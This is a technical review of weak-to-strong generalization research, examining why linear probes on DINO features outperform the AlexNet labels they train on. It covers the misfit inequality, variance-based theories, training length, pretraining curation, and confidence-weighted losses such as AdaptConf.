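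The ImageNet results look like a mixture of these cases. The ViT-B/8 student clearly beat AlexNet, so many errors must have cancelled. It also finished well below its ceiling, so the wrong labels still lowered its accuracy a lot. Part of that loss would occur even if the errors were perfectly scattered, since 23 right labels per class carry less information than 40.

### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, NeurIPS 2024) proves a theorem based on the idea that there are errors the student cannot copy. The theorem covers regression, where a model predicts a number for each example and its error is the squared distance from the true value.

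The argument is geometric. A model's predictions for all the examples can be treated as the coordinates of a single point. The true answers are then a point T, and the weak labels are a point W. The student's features determine which points it can reach. Training on the weak labels moves it to S, the reachable point closest to W.

The theorem needs two assumptions about the set of reachable points. The first is *realizability*, which means that the set contains T, so some choice of weights would make the student exactly right. The second is *convexity*, which means that a blend of any two reachable predictions is reachable too. The proof then goes as follows:

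1. T and S are both in the set, so by convexity the whole straight line between them is in the set.
2. S is the closest reachable point to W, so a small step from S towards T cannot bring the student any closer to W.
3. The angle at S between the direction of T and the direction of W is therefore at least 90 degrees.
4. In a triangle with such an angle, the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the other two squares (Pythagoras's theorem, with "at least" in place of "equals").

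The opposite side runs from W to T, and its squared length is the supervisor's error. The other two sides give the student's error and the *misfit*, which is the squared distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Rearranging the terms gives

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose there are two examples with true answers (0, 0) and weak labels (3, 4), and the student's features let it change only its first answer, leaving the second at 0. The closest it can get to the weak labels is (3, 0). The supervisor's error is 3² + 4² = 25, the misfit is 4² = 16, and the student's error is 3² = 9, which equals 25 − 16. The student has a lower error than its supervisor because it copies the first mistake in full but can't represent the second.

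The student can also do better than the inequality guarantees. If it could only reach points on the axis between −1 and 1, training would stop at (1, 0). The misfit would be 2² + 4² = 20, so the inequality would guarantee an error of at most 5, but the actual error would be 1.

The theorem's inequality applies to a student that fits the weak labels as closely as it can but still can't match them exactly. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since a probe with random weights would disagree with AlexNet on almost every photograph and be useless. If the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain.

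Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence on what the student cannot do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, they argue that a student unable to fit its teacher's function may not really be stronger, and may just have a different bias. This is a fair objection to the word "strong", but it does little to weaken the explanation of the ImageNet result. The student there is a linear probe with far fewer trainable weights than AlexNet. It has an advantage because its features suit the classes, and the explanation doesn't require it to be able to represent everything AlexNet can.

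### The test with AlexNet and DINO

Image classifiers produce probabilities and usually train on cross-entropy, so a theorem about squared error doesn't cover them directly. Early in 2025, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extended the inequality to classification. Under the same two assumptions, the student's cross-entropy loss on the true labels is at most the supervisor's loss minus the misfit, which here is the reversed Kullback–Leibler loss the student trains on.

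Ordinary linear probes do not form a convex set, because averaging two probes' probabilities usually gives predictions that no single probe could produce. The student in this experiment therefore had 100 heads, since a weighted average of many heads can approximate these predictions. The proof leaves an error term proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of classes and k is the number of heads. With 100 heads, √(c/k) is about 0.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

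The researchers trained students with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads and compared the misfit with the actual reduction in loss. On every dataset except ImageNet, the two came closer together as the number of heads rose. The researchers suspect that 100 heads were too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

On both image datasets, the student that disagreed more with AlexNet had lower loss and higher accuracy. The theory predicts this, but the test is weak because each dataset had only two students, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, and ViT-B/8 is the better network anyway. Better features could make a student both more accurate and less like AlexNet, even if the inequality were wrong. A stronger test would compare many students of similar quality.

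The theory also predicts that the loss will fall by at least the misfit, but on the real datasets it fell by less. The researchers attribute this largely to a failure of the realizability assumption, because their strong models had a substantial loss even when trained on true labels. The assumption is clearly false on ImageNet, where a probe on ViT-B/8 misclassifies about one photograph in five even when trained on true labels for the full training set.

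If the student cannot reach the truth, it can end up worse than its supervisor. In the two-example case, suppose the weak labels stay at (3, 4) and the student stays on the horizontal axis, but the truth moves to (0, 3). The supervisor's error is now 3² + 1² = 10. The student trains exactly as before and ends at (3, 0), so the misfit is still 16, but its error is now 3² + 3² = 18.

To check their diagnosis, the researchers scored both models against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, which guarantees that the target is reachable. Misfit and gain then matched more closely, which supports the idea that realizability was the problem, although the new target is wrong about many photographs.

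Charikar and colleagues had already proved a version for regression in which the student cannot quite represent the truth. It adds an error term that grows with the square root of the distance between the truth and the student's best possible predictions, and other terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. These terms matter little when the student's features are nearly perfect for the task. On ImageNet, where the student's ceiling is 75 percent, they could exceed the misfit, so the theorem gives no useful number. The theorem also bounds loss, whereas PGR depends on accuracy, and a model's loss can fall without changing any of its top answers.

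### Mistakes the student can reproduce

If the student beats its labels because it cannot copy their errors, then equally accurate labels with different kinds of errors should produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this on text in an appendix to the original paper.

In one experiment, linear probes were trained on a language model's features for SciQ, a set of science questions. The weak supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The supervisor's probe used only some of the features and the student's used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

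The student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were right, so it must have been copying some mistakes. A second set of labels came from flipping true labels at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. The two sets of labels were equally accurate, so the difference in the students' improvement was due to the pattern of the errors.

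A third set of labels combined the two by adding random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This may also explain why deliberately adding noise did not help in separate experiments with full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels, the students imitated their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

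In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every question with a sentence stating whether the weak supervisor had labeled the answer as correct. The student could then copy those labels by reading the sentence, without using any of its own knowledge. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, although the weak labels had not changed.

Burns and colleagues worry that this could happen with superhuman systems. Such a system would probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it might easily predict a human rater's mistakes. In their ordinary text experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors.

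AlexNet's errors on ImageNet probably lie between random flips and errors the student can copy perfectly. They are partly predictable from the picture, but a probe on DINO's features has no direct access to AlexNet's features. Burns and colleagues did not run the random-flip comparison on images. It would take little extra work, because the photographs and stored features could be reused. An experimenter would replace 43.4 percent of the true labels of the 40,000 photographs with random classes and train the usual ViT-B/8 probe. If its accuracy came close to 74.9 percent, nearly all of the student's remaining shortfall would be due to the pattern in AlexNet's errors. If it stayed near 64 percent, the main problem would be too few correct labels.

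A second control could separate the two ways of learning an error. The experimenter would keep the rate at which AlexNet confuses each pair of classes, but choose at random which photographs get the wrong label. Whippets would still be labeled as Italian greyhounds as often as before, but no longer mainly in indoor photographs. If a student trained on these labels did better than the original student, the original had been learning which photographs AlexNet gets wrong.

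### Different features, different mistakes

The misfit theorem takes the supervisor's errors as given. In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (February 2025), Dong, Li and colleagues asked where such errors come from and which of them a student inherits. Their answer concerns *variance*, the part of a model's error that would change if the model were trained on a different random sample of data.

Their illustration is a classifier that has to recognise the make of a car. A weak supervisor might rely on the shape of the body, which is complicated, while a strong student relies on the logo. The supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so it links some body shapes to the wrong make. Those mistakes are almost unrelated to logos, so they act as random noise in the student's training, and the student can average them away with enough labelled pictures. If both models relied on body shape,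 the student could copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Dong and colleagues made this exact for linear regression. Let d_w be the number of independent feature directions the supervisor uses, d_s the number the student uses and d_o the overlap between them. The supervisor trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and the student trains on N weak labels. Then

supervisor's variance = σ² · d_w / n

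student's variance = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) · [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)]

When n is large, the factors in front are almost equal, so we only need to compare d_w with the bracketed expression. The first term in the brackets is the noise the student inherits through shared features, and more weak labels do not reduce it. The second term is the noise in features that only the supervisor uses, and it shrinks as N grows.

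In their simulations, the supervisor used 200 directions and the student used 100. With an overlap of 10 and, say, 10,000 weak labels, the term in brackets is 10 + 0.01 × 190 = 11.9, so the student has about 6 percent of the supervisor's variance. With an overlap of 90, the term is 91.1, and the student has about 46 percent of the supervisor's variance. The simulations followed the predictions, but when the true labels contained very little noise, the student could fail to beat its supervisor because there was little variance to remove.

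Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on two image tasks, neither of them ImageNet. The first was estimating people's ages from 23,708 face photographs. The student used features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the supervisors were five ResNets of different sizes. The student tended to recover more of the gap with the three larger ResNets, whose features overlapped less with its own (about 58 percent of their directions, compared with 86 percent for the two smaller ones). The larger ResNets also used more directions than CLIP, while the smaller ones used fewer. According to the theory, this helps too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of overlap.

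In the second task, which was a better test, the models had to decide whether coloured handwritten digits were below five. All four supervisors used between 117 and 128 feature directions, but the overlap with the DINOv2 student was about 6 or 7 for two of them and below 2 for the other two. PGR was higher where the overlap was smaller. On both tasks, PGR also rose when the researchers added noise to the true labels before training, as it should if the student's advantage comes from removing noise.

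The formula probably explains little of the AlexNet result. It assumes that noise in the true labels causes most of the supervisor's error, but nearly all of AlexNet's training labels were correct. AlexNet makes mistakes mainly because its features are not good enough, and another training set of the same size would hardly change that. The broader idea may still apply, because if AlexNet's mistakes depend on details that DINO's features don't capture, they will act like random noise in the student's training, whatever their cause.

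The re-run with ten retrained AlexNets hints at this, because the students' accuracies hardly varied. But students with similar accuracies can still make different predictions, and the ten supervisors differed only in their last layer.

### How long the student trains

A student that cannot copy its supervisor's mistakes early in training may copy them later, so the length of training should matter. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed this for two small convnets, a linear supervisor and a student with a second layer that let it respond to more complicated patterns.

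Each artificial image has three patches, two with evidence about the class and one with noise. Some of the evidence is easy to learn and some is hard. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be easy and the tail hard. The supervisor can learn faces but not tails, so it labels any image with a face correctly and has to guess when there are only tails. When an image contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can use it to learn about tails. The student can then recognise a dog by its tail alone, which the supervisor cannot do.

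With plenty of data, this happens early in training. Oh and colleagues proved that at some point the student classifies every training image correctly, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly. Its loss on the weak labels is still large at that point. Further training can reduce the loss only by fitting the wrong labels too, and the student may then unlearn the hard evidence. The researchers saw this second phase in simulations but did not prove it. A student trained on 20,000 images became almost perfectly accurate, then fell back towards its supervisor's accuracy of 85 percent.

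With less data, the student memorises the noise in individual images. A student trained on 2,000 images still beat its supervisor at the end of training, because it had stored the wrong labels as isolated exceptions, but a student trained on only 75 images failed to beat its supervisor. Early stopping is therefore not always necessary, even in this model.

Oh and colleagues also used real pictures of pairs of handwritten digits. They dimmed some digits to make them hard and surrounded them with random noise. The student trained on 500 images was slightly less accurate than its supervisor (84.6 compared with 86.1 percent). It was 2.4 points better than its supervisor with 1,000 images, but only 0.7 points better with 2,500. The pattern fits the theory, but the accuracies varied by up to four points over five runs. Every student trained for 300 epochs, so the experiment shows the effect of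 more data but does not test whether longer training does harm.

Medvedev and colleagues found that, in a simpler model, the student had to stop training early to beat its supervisor. Their networks have a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer, much like a linear probe on frozen features. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more random features. If it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor. But gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the features first, and the true answers depend mainly on those. The supervisor's mistakes depend partly on weaker patterns, so a student that stops in time avoids many of those mistakes.

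They also proved that if the supervisor is as good as its features allow, the student's squared error cannot be smaller than a constant times the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) showed that a standard type of network can reach this limit, under a simplifying assumption about the features and for a particular kind of target. At the limit, halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's to a quarter. The student of a worse supervisor would keep a larger share of that supervisor's error, which fits Liu and Alahi's finding that PGR fell as they made AlexNet worse.

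A small training set may also prevent copying, even without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has exactly the same capacity as its supervisor and trains until it fits the weak labels completely. In linear regression, having few examples can leave such a student too constrained to reproduce the supervisor. This probably doesn't explain the ViT-B/8 result, since that probe learned only 768 weights per class from 40,000 photographs.

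The image experiments give no clear sign that long training hurts. The ViT-B/8 student in the re-run trained for many more epochs than the original and was more accurate. But its learning rate fell during training and may have started lower, so it may not have fitted AlexNet's labels any more closely despite the extra epochs.

A direct test would measure, after every epoch, the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy and how often it repeats AlexNet's mistakes on the training photographs. If overtraining does harm here, accuracy should peak and then fall while the student repeats more and more of those mistakes.

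## Did the student already know the classes?

AlexNet's mistakes cancel best when photographs of the same class have similar features, and DINO learns such features without class labels. Burns and colleagues saw the absence of labels as an advantage over their text experiments, where the student may have learned the answers in pretraining.

### The leakage worry

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and some of that text answers questions that researchers later use as tests. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage*. They think it highly likely that the pretraining data of their GPT-4 models contained questions like those in SciQ in some form. If so, the weak labels only had to bring out a kind of answer already common in the data.

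A superhuman system might not have this advantage. People cannot write down answers that are beyond them, so the system would have to develop its abilities another way, such as through self-supervised or reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent and suspect that they would be harder to elicit, which would make the results on text too optimistic.

DINO was pretrained on photographs without text, and nobody can prompt it for an answer. Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment "does not have the pretraining leakage disanalogy", and that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that was only latent.

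The claim is literally correct, since AlexNet's labels are the first class names the student trains on. But people can influence what a network learns without class names, for example by choosing its training photographs.

### How separate the classes already were

The nearest-neighbour vote described earlier gives a rough measure of how well a network's features group the classes. Unlike a linear probe, the vote cannot learn to ignore irrelevant features. If backgrounds dominated the features, a photo of a whippet on a sofa would be closest to photos of other things on sofas, and the vote would misclassify it even if a probe could classify it correctly.

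The table compares the two methods on ImageNet, using true labels for both. The figures for ViT-B/8 and ResNet-50 come from Caron and colleagues, and those in the other two rows come from *DINOv2*. MAE (masked autoencoder) is another self-supervised method. It hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.

| Pretrained network | Nearest-neighbour vote (%) | Linear probe (%) | Difference (points) |
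|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 0.6 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 2.7 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 75.3 | 7.8 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 49.4 | 76.6 | 27.2 |

For the DINO vision transformers, a trained probe is only slightly more accurate than a vote among each photograph's nearest neighbors. Photographs of the same class are already close together in DINO's features, so the classes are nearly separate before the student is trained on any weak labels. Judging by the probe, MAE's features contain almost as much information about the classes, but the neighbor vote is wrong more than half the time. MAE also learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs, so DINO's tight grouping must come partly from its training method as well as its data.

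The vote is limited evidence because it uses true labels for the entire training set. It could still classify a class accurately if the class consisted of many small, scattered groups, as long as each group contained some labelled photographs. When Caron and colleagues used only 1 percent of the labels, about 13 per class, accuracy with ViT-S/16 fell from 74.5 to 61.3 percent. Thirteen examples are therefore enough to cover most of a typical class, but the classes are not single compact clusters.

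A more direct test is to group the photographs without labels. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) did this for random subsets of the ImageNet classes, with 50 validation photographs per class. Clustering on DINO features was 91.3 percent accurate for 50 classes, 88.0 percent for 100 and 83.1 percent for 200. Features from a ResNet-50 trained with labels gave 91.2, 87.5 and 82.2 percent, so training with labels gave no advantage in clustering.

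These figures are somewhat better than clustering all 1,000 classes would give, because a random subset leaves out most of the pairs that are hard to tell apart. For example, only about 4 percent of random 200-class subsets would contain both the whippet and the Italian greyhound.

If the clusters were perfect, one correct label per cluster would be enough, or 1,000 in all, and AlexNet supplied about 22,600 correct labels. The real clusters are imperfect, so AlexNet's wrong labels can still cause errors in the student, probably most often where similar classes overlap.

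A simple control would show how much of the gain comes from naming groups already present in the DINO features. An experimenter could cluster the 40,000 training photographs by those features, name each cluster after AlexNet's most common label in it, and give each test photograph the name of its nearest cluster. If this reached about 64 percent accuracy, naming alone would be enough to explain the ViT-B/8 student's gain.

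### Human categories in the pretraining photographs

DINO's pretraining used the ImageNet training photographs, which the organisers had collected one class at a time. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers gathered candidate photographs for each class and paid workers to vote on whether each one really showed it. A photograph that left the voters unsure was unlikely to get in. The resulting dataset has a thousand classes of similar size, and borderline cases are rarer in it than in the world.

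The selection of images also determines which distinctions come up often. ImageNet's classes include 120 dog breeds, so DINO was pretrained on roughly 150,000 photographs of dogs. People had sorted these photographs by breed, although DINO wasn't given the breed names. A random sample of the world's photographs would contain far fewer whippets, and a network trained on it would be less likely to learn features that distinguish them from other dogs.

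Most ImageNet photographs also centre on one object, which suits DINO's method of matching different crops of the same image. When a whippet fills most of the picture, the crops tend to show parts of the whippet, and matching them gives those parts similar representations. In a busy street scene, one crop might show a bus and another a shop window, so the network would learn much less about either object from matching them.

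Caron and colleagues showed how much the choice of unlabelled photographs can matter. They pretrained one ViT-S/16 on ImageNet and another on 1.2 million photographs of landmarks, both without labels, then tested how well each could find other pictures of a given building. On photographs of Oxford, the landmark network scored 51.5 in mean average precision, a standard measure of search quality, and the ImageNet network scored 41.8. On photographs of Paris, the scores were 75.3 and 63.1. Neither network had seen labels, so the landmark network's advantage came from pretraining on photographs that suited the task.

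Labels did influence DINO's design, however. Caron and colleagues compared many versions of the method, varying patch size, crop size and several other settings, by their accuracy on ImageNet. Leaving out the small crops reduced the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour vote from 72.8 to 67.9 percent, and replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error reduced it to 52.6. *DINOv2* reports that most self-supervised methods used accuracy on the ImageNet validation set as "a debugging signal". Burns and colleagues later trained and tested their students on the 50,000 photographs in that set.

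I don't think this is leakage in the original sense, because a few dozen design decisions can't give a network the labels of 50,000 photographs, though they can favour methods that happen to group photographs the way ImageNet does.

The later DINOv2 networks, which Liu and Alahi used as students, have closer ties to ImageNet. Their developers started from an earlier method, iBOT, and chose changes to it explicitly for their effect on the nearest-neighbour vote. Together, the changes raised the vote's accuracy from 74.5 to 82.0 percent, but the linear probe's only from 83.2 to 84.5 percent. They mainly improved how the features were grouped, and did much less to increase the class information a probe could find in them.

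DINOv2's 142 million pretraining photographs also came largely from ImageNet or from a search for pictures like it. *DINOv2* lists three relevant portions:

- 14.2 million photographs from ImageNet-22k, the larger collection with about 22,000 categories
- 56.8 million web pictures that resemble photographs in ImageNet-22k
- 41.0 million web pictures that resemble the training photographs of the 1,000-class version, 32 for each

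Together they make up about 79 percent of the total. The developers searched by visual similarity, without captions or labels, and removed near-duplicates of the test and validation photographs. Direct leakage is therefore unlikely here too, but the 1,000 classes strongly influenced which pictures the network learned from.

### Groups without names

A defender of the experiment can accept all of this and argue that well-separated groups without names are what "latent knowledge" means, and that AlexNet's labels supply the names. Burns and colleagues describe the student as having had "indirect pretraining" for the task, so evidence that DINO's features group the classes well supports their account of how elicitation works.

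DINO's features also group images into categories that ImageNet's organisers did not select for. Caron and colleagues tested a ViT-S/16 on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, though ImageNet's 1,000 classes include only a handful. The nearest-neighbour vote was right 89.1 percent of the time and a linear classifier 96.4 percent. This 7.3-point gap is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the same two methods on ImageNet, so the features group flowers less neatly relative to what a classifier can extract. Even so, the vote's high accuracy would be hard to explain if DINO could only reproduce the categories behind its pretraining data.

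*DINOv2* reports a more directly relevant comparison. The researchers pretrained the same large vision transformer on different image collections and measured its accuracy on the usual 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 85.9 percent with ImageNet-22k and fell only to 85.3 percent when they removed all the photographs belonging to those classes. With 142 million uncurated pictures from the web, it was 83.3 percent.

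A network can therefore learn features that suit the ImageNet classes without pretraining on photographs selected for those classes. But the reduced ImageNet-22k still contains about 21,000 categories that people chose from the same dictionary. The network also has 1.1 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as ViT-B/8, and a smaller one might depend more on selected data. Without curation, accuracy also fell more on tasks that require fine distinctions. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it fell from 81.1 percent with ImageNet-22k to 68.0 percent with the uncurated pictures. Telling ImageNet's dog breeds apart requires similar distinctions.

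All these figures come from classifiers trained on true labels, so although they show that good features can exist without matching pretraining data, they don't show how well a weak supervisor could elicit them. Burns and colleagues found some evidence with text that training on a task's unlabelled data first helps elicitation. Before training language models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, they trained them to predict the text of both good and bad answers, without the preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percent, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. DINO's pretraining on ImageNet photographs was similar preparation and may have made the classes easier to elicit with AlexNet's labels.

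So the experiment shows that weak labels can elicit a distinction that no label had taught the student. This answers the worry about leakage as Burns and colleagues first stated it. It is weaker evidence about superhuman abilities, because people had used the same 1,000 categories to choose the pretraining photographs, and they could not sort a collection by distinctions they cannot make. Whether code is safe to run, for instance, might be a minor feature of a system's representations, far less prominent than the programming language or the program's length.

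### Students and tasks that would test it better

The most obvious improvement is to use a student pretrained on uncurated pictures, such as SEERv2, a self-supervised convnet with ten billion parameters trained on two billion Instagram images. *DINOv2* lists SEERv2's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet as 79.8 percent, almost the same as the 80.1 percent for DINO's ViT-B/8. If AlexNet's labels brought both students to similar accuracy, it would matter little how DINO's photographs were selected. Uncurated pictures still reflect what people like to photograph, so using them would not remove human categories completely.

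An MAE student would test whether elicitation depends on the student already grouping images by class. Its probe is nearly as accurate as DINO's, but its classes are much less separate. If it recovered about as much of the gap as the ViT-B/8 student, elicitation would not depend on such groups. The original two students provide only weak evidence. ResNet-50 has looser groups than ViT-B/8 but a higher PGR, which suggests that tight groups are unnecessary, but ViT-B/8 has the higher PGR when the full-training-set ceilings are used.

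Experimenters could also keep the DINO student and change the task so that the correct labels cut across the visual groups. For example, the student could classify photographs as indoor or outdoor, which would group some whippets with teapots and others with tractors. The student would still have to score well when trained on true labels. Otherwise, a low score after training on weak labels would only mean that the features lacked the information.

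Experiments in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) come close to this. They use tasks in which pictures can be grouped by background instead of by class. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier can often predict the type of bird from the background. The exceptions, such as a duck in a forest, form a minority group.

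Liu and colleagues' theory compares the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, η_ℓ, with its share of the pictures the supervisor labels for the student, η_u. If the two shares are equal, the student beats its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. They found support for the theory on several image datasets, including ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes.

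A competing visual group is therefore not enough to prevent weak-to-strong generalization. But the theory assumes that both models' features contain everything needed for the right answer, and that the student's features separate the object from its background more cleanly than the supervisor's. It does not cover a student whose features capture the right distinction weakly or not at all.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* moves further from ImageNet by using satellite images and wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. DINO's pretraining photographs were not selected for either task. But the supervisors had to label pictures from unfamiliar camera locations or later periods, so a poor result could come from their labels as easily as from DINO's features. Training AlexNet on pictures from the same cameras and periods as those it labels would be a cleaner test.

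## Does it help to let the student trust its own predictions?

When AlexNet labels a whippet as an Italian greyhound, plain cross-entropy training pushes the student towards "Italian greyhound", even if its DINO features fit "whippet" better. One remedy is to include the student's own prediction in the loss, with either a fixed weight or a weight computed for each image. With AlexNet as the supervisor, both versions beat plain training on ImageNet by a little over one percentage point.

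### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues designed the fixed-weight version, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, for their text tasks. For one example it is

loss = (1 − a) · CE(student, weak label) + a · CE(student, student's own hard label)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and a is a number between 0 and 1. The student's own hard label is the class it currently ranks first, so the second term rewards the student for becoming more certain of its present answer. Burns and colleagues set a to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, presumably because a new classifier's first guesses are close to random.

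The two terms are equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, which is (1 − a) times the weak label plus a times the student's own hard label. In the earlier whippet example, AlexNet gave "Italian greyhound" a probability of 0.45, "whippet" 0.40 and all other classes 0.15. With a = 0.5, the blended label depends on the student's current answer:

| Student's current answer | Italian greyhound | Whippet | Other classes |
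|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 0.225 | 0.70 | 0.075 |
| Italian greyhound | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.075 |

If the student already ranks "whippet" first, the blended label does too, so training no longer pushes the student toward AlexNet's wrong answer. But if the student ranks "Italian greyhound" first, the loss makes it more confident in that wrong answer.

The same thing happens with any other class. At a = 0.5, the student's current answer gets at least half of the blended label, so it remains the most probable class unless the supervisor puts all its probability on a different one. The supervisor's label for a photograph therefore no longer determines the student's final answer, which depends more on what the student had learned from similar photographs by the time its own predictions began to count toward the label.

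Trusting its own predictions can help the student if it learns the general pattern before the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose again that AlexNet labels 23 whippets correctly and mislabels the 17 photographed indoors. Early in training, the student may have learned what whippets look like but not yet how to distinguish a sofa from a lawn. It would then classify the indoor whippets correctly, and the confidence term would help it keep those answers. But if AlexNet called 29 of the 40 whippets Italian greyhounds, the student's early answer would probably be wrong, and the confidence term would reinforce it.

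### Why the balancing threshold does not carry over

A student rewarded for its own certainty could drift towards giving the same answer to every example. To prevent this on tasks with two possible answers, the loss that Burns and colleagues used also sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no" separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples become "yes".

Suppose a batch has four examples, and the student gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. An ordinary cut-off of 0.5 would label all four "yes". The balancing rule puts the cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8, so the last two become "no". This is reasonable only because the researchers had balanced their datasets, so about half of the right answers were "yes". For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak supervisor's predictions.

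The rule made little difference for most of the models and datasets tested, but it improved results significantly in a few cases. Some other losses that reward certainty gave negative results without rebalancing.

A single cut-off can't separate 1,000 classes. Balancing them would require correcting each class's score individually, and a batch contains far too few photographs to set those corrections. The original ImageNet experiment used batches of 128. A random batch of that size contains about 120 different classes on average, which leaves about 880 with no photographs. The right quota for those classes would be zero, but nobody could identify them without the true labels.

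Quotas make more sense for the whole training set, which has about 40 photographs per class. Because the experimenters store the DINO features, they could classify all 40,000 photographs after each epoch and adjust the scores until every class received about 40. But this would be a new method with its own settings to tune. Burns and colleagues describe their balancing rule as practical only for tasks with few classes.

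Burns and colleagues put the confidence loss in their released code for two-way classification, which is separate from the image code. Their published ImageNet results cover only plain training.

Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that needs no balancing and would work with any number of classes. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the student gives "whippet" 0.60 and "Italian greyhound" 0.30, multiplying by AlexNet's probabilities gives 0.24 and 0.135. Ignoring the other classes, the new label is 64 percent whippet. In preliminary experiments this loss beat plain training on two text tasks, but it did poorly compared with the auxiliary confidence loss.

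### A separate weight for every photograph

Two months after the original paper, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed *adaptive confidence distillation*, or AdaptConf. It drops the balancing rule and replaces the fixed weight a with a weight b that changes from photograph to photograph:

loss = (1 − b) · CE(student, weak label) + b · CE(student, student's own hard label)

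b = exp(CE(student, student's own hard label)) / [exp(CE(student, student's own hard label)) + exp(CE(student, supervisor's hard label))]

Guo and colleagues reason that a student is confident when its probabilities are close to its own hard label. They describe the weight b as letting the student judge when to put its own prediction ahead of the supervisor's, so we would expect b to be large when a confident student disagrees with its supervisor.

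The formula printed in the February 2024 paper has the opposite effect. Let s be the student's probability for its own top class, and w its probability for the class the supervisor ranks first. The cross-entropy loss against a hard label is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that class, so the exponentials turn into 1/s and 1/w:

b = (1/s) / (1/s + 1/w) = w / (s + w)

Since s is the student's highest probability, w cannot be larger than s, and b cannot be larger than one half. A few values show what follows:

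| Student's probability for its own top class (s) | Student's probability for the supervisor's class (w) | Weight on the student's own answer (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 (same class) | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The student's answer counts least when the student is sure the supervisor is wrong. In the whippet example, a student that gives "whippet" 0.90 and "Italian greyhound" 0.01 would train on a blended label of about 0.41 for "whippet" and 0.45 for "Italian greyhound". That is almost exactly AlexNet's original label, so training pulls the student back towards the mistake.

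However, the student may not end up making the mistake. As it becomes less certain, b rises and the pull weakens. When the student reaches 0.60 for "whippet" and 0.30 for "Italian greyhound", b is one third, and the blended label has the same values. If training treats b as a constant in each update, and this is the only photograph, the student stops there. It still answers "whippet", but with 60 percent confidence. With a fixed weight of 0.5, it would settle at 70 percent.

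As printed, AdaptConf sets b to 0.5 when the student agrees with AlexNet and to a smaller value when they disagree. The two methods therefore give the same result when the models agree.

Changing the formula to s / (s + w) would match the paper's description. The confident student's own answer would then get a weight of 0.99. But the weight could never fall below one half, even at the start of training, so this version might give the supervisor's labels too little influence.

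The released program may calculate b differently from the printed formula. Guo and colleagues report that b equalled 0.5 for a growing share of validation images during training, which they take as a sign that the student was learning the supervisor's correct answers. That finding fits either formula, because both give exactly 0.5 whenever the models agree, even on a wrong answer.

The method has a temperature setting, T, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities by replacing s and w with s^(1/T) and w^(1/T) in the formula for b. For the student with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, raising T from 1 to 8 increases b from 0.01 to 0.36. Guo and colleagues varied T from 0.1 to 8 and the fixed weight a from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that accuracy changed less with T than with a. This may be partly because the formula keeps b between 0 and 0.5 for every T, while a = 0.9 makes the student's own guess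 nine tenths of the label.

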